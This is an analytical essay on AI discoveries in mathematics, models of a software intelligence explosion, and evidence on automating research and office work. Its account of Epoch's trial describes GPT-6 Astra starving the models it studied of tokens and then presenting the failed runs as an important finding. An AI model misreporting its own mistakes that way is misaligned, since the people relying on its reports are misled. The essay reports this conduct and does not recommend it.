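Alpöge published the proof only as code, about 17 million lines of it, in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. A mathematician who studied ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to finish.

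Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than 1/200 the length of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with help from three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of one arithmetic bound. The gaps in both accounts are in the hardest part of the argument, the arithmetic that produces the upper limit.

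By early December, people could follow the outline of the proof but not its central part. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it.

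Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and gain insight from, so the code doesn't count as one. The code establishes that the hypothesis is true whether or not it is called a proof, so their argument matters more for judging the ideas. Until someone explains the central step, nobody can tell whether it contains a new idea that would be useful elsewhere or is a very long calculation with known tools.

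### Search, recombination and new concepts

Experts have found recombination most often in the proofs they understand best. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's description of the result, an infinite family of arrangements in which that distance occurs substantially more often than in the best earlier ones. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved on its result within weeks. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week of the announcement, others had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

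Language models may be good at combining known ideas across fields because they are trained on the literature of all of them, while a specialist knows the tools of only one or two well. If a proof needs one tool from each of two fields among 50, there are 1,225 possible pairs of fields, and few people know both fields in more than a handful of those pairs. This advantage is mainly quantitative, since it comes from the breadth of a model's memory, but it can lead to ideas that no individual had come close to.

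In other cases AI found a better way to look at a problem. Physics World describes another of Erdős's problems, which had been open for 60 years. People had always started from Erdős's own probabilistic formulation, but a language model started elsewhere and reached a correct proof in less than a page. Jared Lichtman of Stanford compared it to a proof from "The Book", the imaginary volume in which Erdős said God kept the most elegant arguments. The proof is so short that a lack of time to write it down can't explain why people hadn't found it. They had been starting from the wrong place, much as Go players had avoided shoulder hits on the fifth line.

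The code in the Unique Games proof is the best candidate for something newly invented. Aaronson also mentions a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers that uses a completely different approach from earlier record-setting methods. But both are new constructions inside existing theories, and they answer questions people had already posed, using terms people had already defined. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in August that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics. The achievements explained so far belong to what Boden calls combinational and exploratory creativity. None has produced a new framework, although experts have explained too few of the October proofs to rule out that any contains the start of one.

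It is harder to say how much came from long search, because companies publish little about failed attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems that Astra had worked on. Willison (2026) understood the tokens to have cost less than $2,000 per problem. OpenAI's wording, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could even mean $2,000 for all ten.

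Either sum is small compared with a mathematician's salary for the years such problems usually take, so these solutions didn't need a vast search once the model was working on the right problem. But Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At the other extreme, roughly ten thousand agents worked on the Navier-Stokes equations.

### Why games and proofs suit AI

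Discovery is easier in games and proofs because a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded and quickly make another. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, each with a definite result to learn from. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero's ideas were new to grandmasters partly because no grandmaster could have had that much practice.

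Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of proving a certain theorem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 95% after 3,000 attempts. With a perfect checker, the operator keeps the attempt that passes. If the checker wrongly accepts even 1% of failed attempts, about ten false proofs pass for every real one, and someone has to read them all. Ideas that a model rarely produces are therefore much more valuable when they can be checked exactly.

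Lean is close to an exact checker of proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities took about a day to certify the result after Alpöge's announcement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate programs confirmed that the statement the code proves is the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. This answers the part of the statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics doubted whether anyone could be certain the proof was correct.

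Proofs without a full machine check are more likely to contain errors. Only some of the October results came with a Lean certificate, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others the next day because of a sign error. Human proofs of similar length are no more reliable. On the day Alpöge published his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres says that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

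A checker also cannot determine whether a question was worth asking or whether a new definition will be useful. Khot, Riemann and Erdős had already chosen the questions and stated them precisely enough for answers to be checked. In a lecture that McBurnett cites, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining and refining proofs. He called finding the right proof of a result, rather than the first one, the most valuable part of the enterprise. In laboratory science and much of AI research, a single test can take weeks or a great deal of computing, so a machine can try far fewer ideas in search of a rare good one.

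### How far beyond people

AI has found ideas that people had not yet discovered, including Move 37, the counterexample on distances and the quasi-Riemann proof. Experts could follow each of them afterwards. Most of the argument about technology requires only ideas of this kind, provided that AI can also find them where checking is slower.

The evidence is weaker for ideas that people would not have reached in practice, even with much more time. Mathematicians didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, which is some evidence for such ideas. But an expert helped guide the proof, and Minzer's group was making progress on a problem close to the Unique Games Conjecture. The original Riemann proof was impractical for anyone to read, but the version from five days later may not be, so the original's length reflects how Alpöge and Claude wrote it more than the ideas in it.

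Nothing in games or mathematics so far gives good reason to think that AI has had an idea no person could understand. The Unique Games code and the central part of the Riemann proof remain obscure, but specialists have had only two months to study the first and two weeks to study the second. Mathematicians often need years to absorb a colleague's difficult proof.

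## AI systems doing AI research

The argument starts with AI research partly because the work is digital. An automated researcher needs only code, data and chips, which its developer already has. A computer can also score much of the work, for example by measuring how well a new model predicts text. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and a strong commercial reason to automate it.

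AI research could also remove an AI's own remaining weaknesses. An AI that took over accountancy could still do only accountancy, but one that took over AI research could look for training methods that would make its successor better at accountancy, law or biology.

AI research is already partly automated. According to Anthropic's own figures, quoted by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

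### The loop on fixed chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, even though the stock of chips stays fixed. Forecasters hold the stock fixed because new chips require factories and data centres that take years to build, while developers can use better software almost at once. If progress would accelerate even without more chips, adding them would speed it up further.

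The loop has four steps.

1. A developer trains an AI that can do all of AI research and runs many copies of it.
2. The copies find improvements in software, such as a better training algorithm or a cheaper way to run the model.
3. The improvements give the developer more copies on the same chips, or better ones for the same training cost.
4. This stronger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones have gone.

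Progress accelerates if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, who write two papers a month. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two, three, and four and a half months, and progress slows.

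If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third a little over one. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The starting speed is uncertain too. Forethought estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until efficiency improved.

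### Diminishing returns

Forecasters summarise the contest between workforce and difficulty in a number called r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If S is software efficiency and C is cumulative research effort, then

S ∝ C^r

To double S, researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. On fixed chips, however, each doubling also provides twice as many copies to do the work. Dividing the effort by the workforce shows that each doubling takes

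2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 2, that is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it is 2^0.43, or about 1.35, and progress slows down. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long.

| r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Five doublings, if the first takes 30 days |
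|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 296 days |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 121 days |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 84 days |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient, so even a fizzle could bring a very fast first year. By Forethought's rough comparison, progress that year might be as fast as the leading AI systems' progress in 2025 from software, chips and spending together. The next five doublings would take about 15 days if r is 2, but more than three and a half years if r is 0.7.

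The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. With a parallelization penalty λ, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If the estimate of r already includes the penalty, a lower λ makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual but doesn't turn one into the other.

The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a given stock of chips can do, and r is zero at that limit. Nobody knows how far the limit is above the level of the first automated researchers.

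### What past progress suggests about r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of people working on it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest estimate was for language models, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two areas were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so the data there are compatible with an r below 1, at which progress would slow down.

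Chan and colleagues averaged these estimates and calculated that, if there were no other bottlenecks, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about 17 months. But the average includes a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research, the opposite of a parallelization penalty. With the same r and a λ of 0.7, the calculation gives about 32 months.

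The estimates of r have biases in both directions. They come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers probably depended on bigger computers. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by counting authors of papers, so defining the field too narrowly or too broadly could bias the result in either direction.

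Forethought estimated from historical evidence that r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is between 1 and 4. It lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a scenario in which the number of chips stops growing. Software progress would accelerate if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1, so the lower range allows for either an intelligence explosion or a slowdown.

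### Experiments need compute

AI researchers, their experiments and the training of the next model all compete for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these three uses as separate possible bottlenecks. If every new idea needs a large test run and there are only enough chips for ten such runs a month, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

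Extra thinking might make up for scarce experiments, because researchers could choose and design them better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far it can by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which reflects how much companies change their mix of compute and researchers when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra researchers from helping, and the loop can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

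Data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 gave two very different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, depending on how compute was measured. The elasticity was 2.58 when compute was measured as a plain quantity, so the two looked like good substitutes. It was about zero when the measure was how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and an intelligence explosion then looked impossible.

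Compute and labor look like substitutes or complements depending on which price is used, because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A given amount of compute became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as happens with substitutes. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so an experiment near their scale became more expensive. Companies still spent a rising share on compute, as happens with complements.

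The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. They include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

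Forethought replies to the compute objection that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. As software becomes more efficient, an experiment of a given size also needs less compute.

But small experiments may miss the most valuable ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale multiplied efficiency by 2,700, while changes that help equally at every scale multiplied it by only about 2.6. If future gains are similar, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding them and would benefit less from the ones they found.

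### The length of each round

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the new model can't help with research until it is trained. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time one generation of AI takes to help produce the next. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and the runaway to infinity seen in simple mathematical models cannot happen.

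Progress could still be faster than exponential, because each round could bring a larger gain than the last. If each round takes at least a month, a year has room for up to twelve, and twelve improvements of 47% each would multiply efficiency a hundredfold. Developers can also shorten the rounds. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency lets a developer cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute for the next model. Training time is therefore a better reason to expect a delay than to rule out an explosion.

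### The last human tasks

The formulas so far assume that AI can do every part of AI research. Suppose instead that it can do 90% of the tasks and people must do the rest. If every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI can increase the amount of research at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law, or a hundredfold if it can do 99% of the tasks.

The limit is looser if researchers can partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of the others. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli thinks most likely, automating nine tenths of the tasks allows up to about 370 times as much research. The tasks left to humans therefore strongly limit the pace of research, but they need not stop it from accelerating if AI keeps taking them over quickly enough.

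Tadepalli's main argument, from October 2026, is that taking over more tasks isn't enough either. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research each chip does on those tasks. Suppose a company's chips run 10,000 copies of a model. When a new model can do another tenth of the tasks, the company spreads the same 10,000 copies over more work. This helps at first, since people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, but the total workforce never exceeds the people plus the 10,000 copies. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

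A sustained acceleration therefore needs both kinds of gain, and the slower one limits its speed. Tadepalli estimated a version of r for each: 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result.

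Efficiency here includes doing an old task better with the same computation. An AI with far better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue would count only as a larger supply of ordinary labour, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by such judgement. It also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

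In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that the usual arguments provide very little.

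One of those arguments comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumed that an increase in a system's intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it cannot show that the same proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

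Thorstad's positive case includes bottlenecks and physical limits, but relies heavily on ideas getting harder to find. His best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort.

The same figures show that r can stay high even as research productivity falls sharply. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which puts r far above 1. This measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so the return to researchers alone was lower.

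Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. These gains look linear because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Still, the fact that the result depends on the scale supports his complaint that nobody has said what it means for a machine to be a thousand times more intelligent. Models built on r mostly avoid this problem by counting labour. Ord says that a model in which AI only becomes more efficient describes a "labour explosion", which is a quantitative gain and need not produce any new kind of idea.

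Thorstad's most persuasive point is that fast growth often stops. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The estimates of r similarly measure past progress and give little indication of how much further it can go. They are better evidence than Chalmers's example, because they cover many doublings and allow for diminishing returns. They make an explosion plausible enough that Thorstad overstates his case when he says its falsity should be uncontroversial, but they don't show that it would last.

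### Tests of automated researchers

Evaluation of the research may not keep up with millions of automated researchers. Human peer review is already unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Automatic scores are more consistent, but they can only measure progress towards a goal that someone has already expressed as a number.

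Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were close to those of the original researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the budget for running the model unspent. The AI reviewers they were told to consult raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In these two projects,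 automated evaluation worked better than automated research.

A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The results show that these models could not carry out weeks of open-ended research on these questions, but two questions are too few to tell how often such agents would succeed in general. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

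Agents do better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

These tasks are close to the work that would drive the loop, because better training methods raise software efficiency. But people had chosen the goal and the measure in advance, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent could find its own direction. An AI that fails at open-ended research could still contribute a lot, since a person could supply the main idea and leave the experiments to it.

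Public contests show a similar division of labour. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a small program used in protein prediction more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts said it used a strategy like theirs but carried it out better. By contrast, people developed Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's numbers during training, which cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. But judgement may not stay a human strength. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

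### Signs of acceleration

Measuring the overall pace of progress avoids having to choose representative tasks, but makes it harder to tell what caused the progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, a change in how developers train and run AI, so the acceleration alone doesn't show that AI was doing the research.

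People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are a more direct measure but a less reliable one. METR (2026) cites a report from Anthropic of about a fourfold gain in productivity and one from METR's own research of about a twofold gain, both with strong warnings. Even if the fourfold figure were correct, AI progress would not necessarily be four times as fast, because researchers who work faster may still have to wait for chips. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, but they had more compute as well as better coding agents.

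Public records showed no clear acceleration in software efficiency gains up to that month. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked progress on seven long-running problems, including improving a chess program, compressing files and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. Progress on none of them sped up as clearly as the discovery of security flaws or mathematical results had. This is evidence that AI has not had a large effect on well-studied public problems, but AI companies may keep their best improvements secret.

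Chan and colleagues judge that AI had not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. They add that much of the data needed to check this is available only inside AI companies.

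## Automating the rest of cognitive work

Aschenbrenner expects the systems produced by automated AI research to go on to do "any and all cognitive work", which includes accountancy, law, management and most other office work. Before an AI can take over a job, it must do the work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using, and employers, customers and sometimes regulators must allow it.

AI research is unusual on all of these points. Much of the work is easy to score, most mistakes waste only some computing time, and the company that builds the automated researcher also uses it. A lawyer may wait years to learn whether the wording of a contract holds up in court, and a bad clause harms a client. Success at AI research is therefore weak evidence that the same system could practise law. It is better evidence that someone could soon build a system that can, because automated researchers could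 write practice tasks for each profession. The researchers would still need to know how experts do their jobs, and much of that knowledge is in private files or has never been written down.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI ability on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

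In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in about September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) about a year later.

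The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, since those times are based on few attempts or, for some tasks, on guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

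A single figure can be very noisy, as Ajeya Cotra of METR found. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval around the 12 hours was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks at the time included few very long ones. November's figure of 27 hours, measured on harder tasks, is close to Cotra's original forecast.

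Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time, so the trend overstates early progress more than recent progress.

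A 27-hour horizon in software doesn't imply a similar horizon in other work. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by looking at a screen and clicking. AI has since improved at those tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration it found in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

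METR's November tests also included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Trials on real work

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Each model attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. The models were each given a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. They had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch graded the output against the standards it applies to its staff.

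The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Models often pass the easier items on a list but fail the one that matters. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but drew a chart with too much information, where an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

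Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, and 11 tasks is a small sample. Epoch does now partly automate basic chart-making, a task that Hong and colleagues had to drop from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

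OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a much larger set of real tasks, those that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference systems. A single researcher's job includes both kinds of work, so an average success rate is a poor guide to whether an agent could replace the researcher.

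Two tests from late 2025 show how much AI's measured performance depends on how the work is set up. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations and gives the AI a full brief and the necessary files for each task. Experts then compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At the test's release, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and a project counts only if the result is good enough for a client. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article gives the best agent's score on this index as 2.5%. In 46% of its failures the work was below professional standard, and in another 36% it was incomplete or malformed. Newer models are far stronger, but the gap between the two scores came from differences in the tests, not from progress between them.

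Benchmarks are easier than jobs for several reasons. Someone has already defined the task, collected the material and written down what counts as success. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out the parts of a job where people disagree about quality. Developers also train models on problems like those in the tests, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a pupil for a university entrance exam. And a model gets credit on a benchmark for answering two thirds of the questions correctly, while a client who orders an audit needs all of it.

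### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 98% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing correctly is about 67% for a 20-step job (0.98^20) and 13% for a 100-step job. To finish the 100-step job correctly nine times in ten, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to time horizons. Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each hour a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The 99% horizon matters more to most employers than the 50% horizon, since few would keep a worker who failed at half of their tasks.

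AI agents may do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR time horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI recorded for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

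In Ord's model, an agent that succeeds about half the time on three-hour tasks should reach 80% on tasks of nearly an hour. OpenAI's agents reached 80% only on tasks about a fifth as long, so length cannot be the only cause of failure. Perhaps the agents often lacked information that a colleague would have had. Some tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks fail whatever the agent does, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Missing information would be a real weakness in an AI worker, but a person would fail at the impossible tasks too.

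Checking and retrying can greatly raise reliability. The table assumes that an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, that a checker catches some share of the mistakes and never rejects correct work, and that the agent gets one fresh attempt at each rejected step.

| Mistakes the checker catches | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 81% | 36% |
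| 90% | 95% | 79% |
| All | 99% | 96% |

These gains depend on the second attempt being independent of the first. If an agent gets a step wrong because it misunderstood the assignment, it will probably get it wrong again, and a checker built on the same model may share the misunderstanding. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might well have accepted the experiment with too few tokens. Even if retrying doesn't help, a checker that notices the mistake is useful because the operator can then pass it to a person.

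### When automation pays

Checking by people costs money, and can cancel the saving from a cheap agent. Let h be the cost of having a person do a task, a the cost of running the agent, c the cost of checking its work and p the chance that the work is acceptable. If a person has to redo every failure from the beginning, using the agent costs a + c + (1 − p)h, which is less than h only when

a + c < p × h

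Suppose a person can do a task for $80, and an agent can attempt it for $5 and succeed 70% of the time. If a person redoes the failures, using the agent saves money only when the attempt and the check together cost less than $56. If checking takes a quarter of an hour and costs $20, the average cost per task is $49. If it takes three quarters of an hour and costs $60, the average is $89, which is more than the person alone would cost. AI is therefore most useful where checking is much quicker than doing the task. A programmer can check code by running a test suite in a minute, but a historian may have to read a whole archive to verify a summary of it.

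The price of the agent matters too. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. That can be worthwhile for a company whose next model may earn billions. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many ordinary tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Employers can use a cheaper model for those tasks if it is good enough, and the cost of a given level of performance is falling fast. So price is more likely to delay the automation of routine work than to prevent it.

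### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI would spread slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged their buildings around many small motors and trained workers and managers for the new layout.

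Much of the knowledge a job requires is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot write it down. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks worse before any instrument shows it. An AI company cannot collect that knowledge from the internet, and may have to learn it slowly inside hospitals, because mistakes there hurt people. Institutions also add delays. If an AI auditor misses a fraud, someone has to be liable, and an insurer needs to know how often this happens before it can price the risk.

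Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests measure the wrong part of a profession. A model can pass a bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Kapoor held to this view in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's new, more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Models also fell short in the two automated research projects that Kapoor studied with Kirgis and colleagues, which ended in rejected papers.

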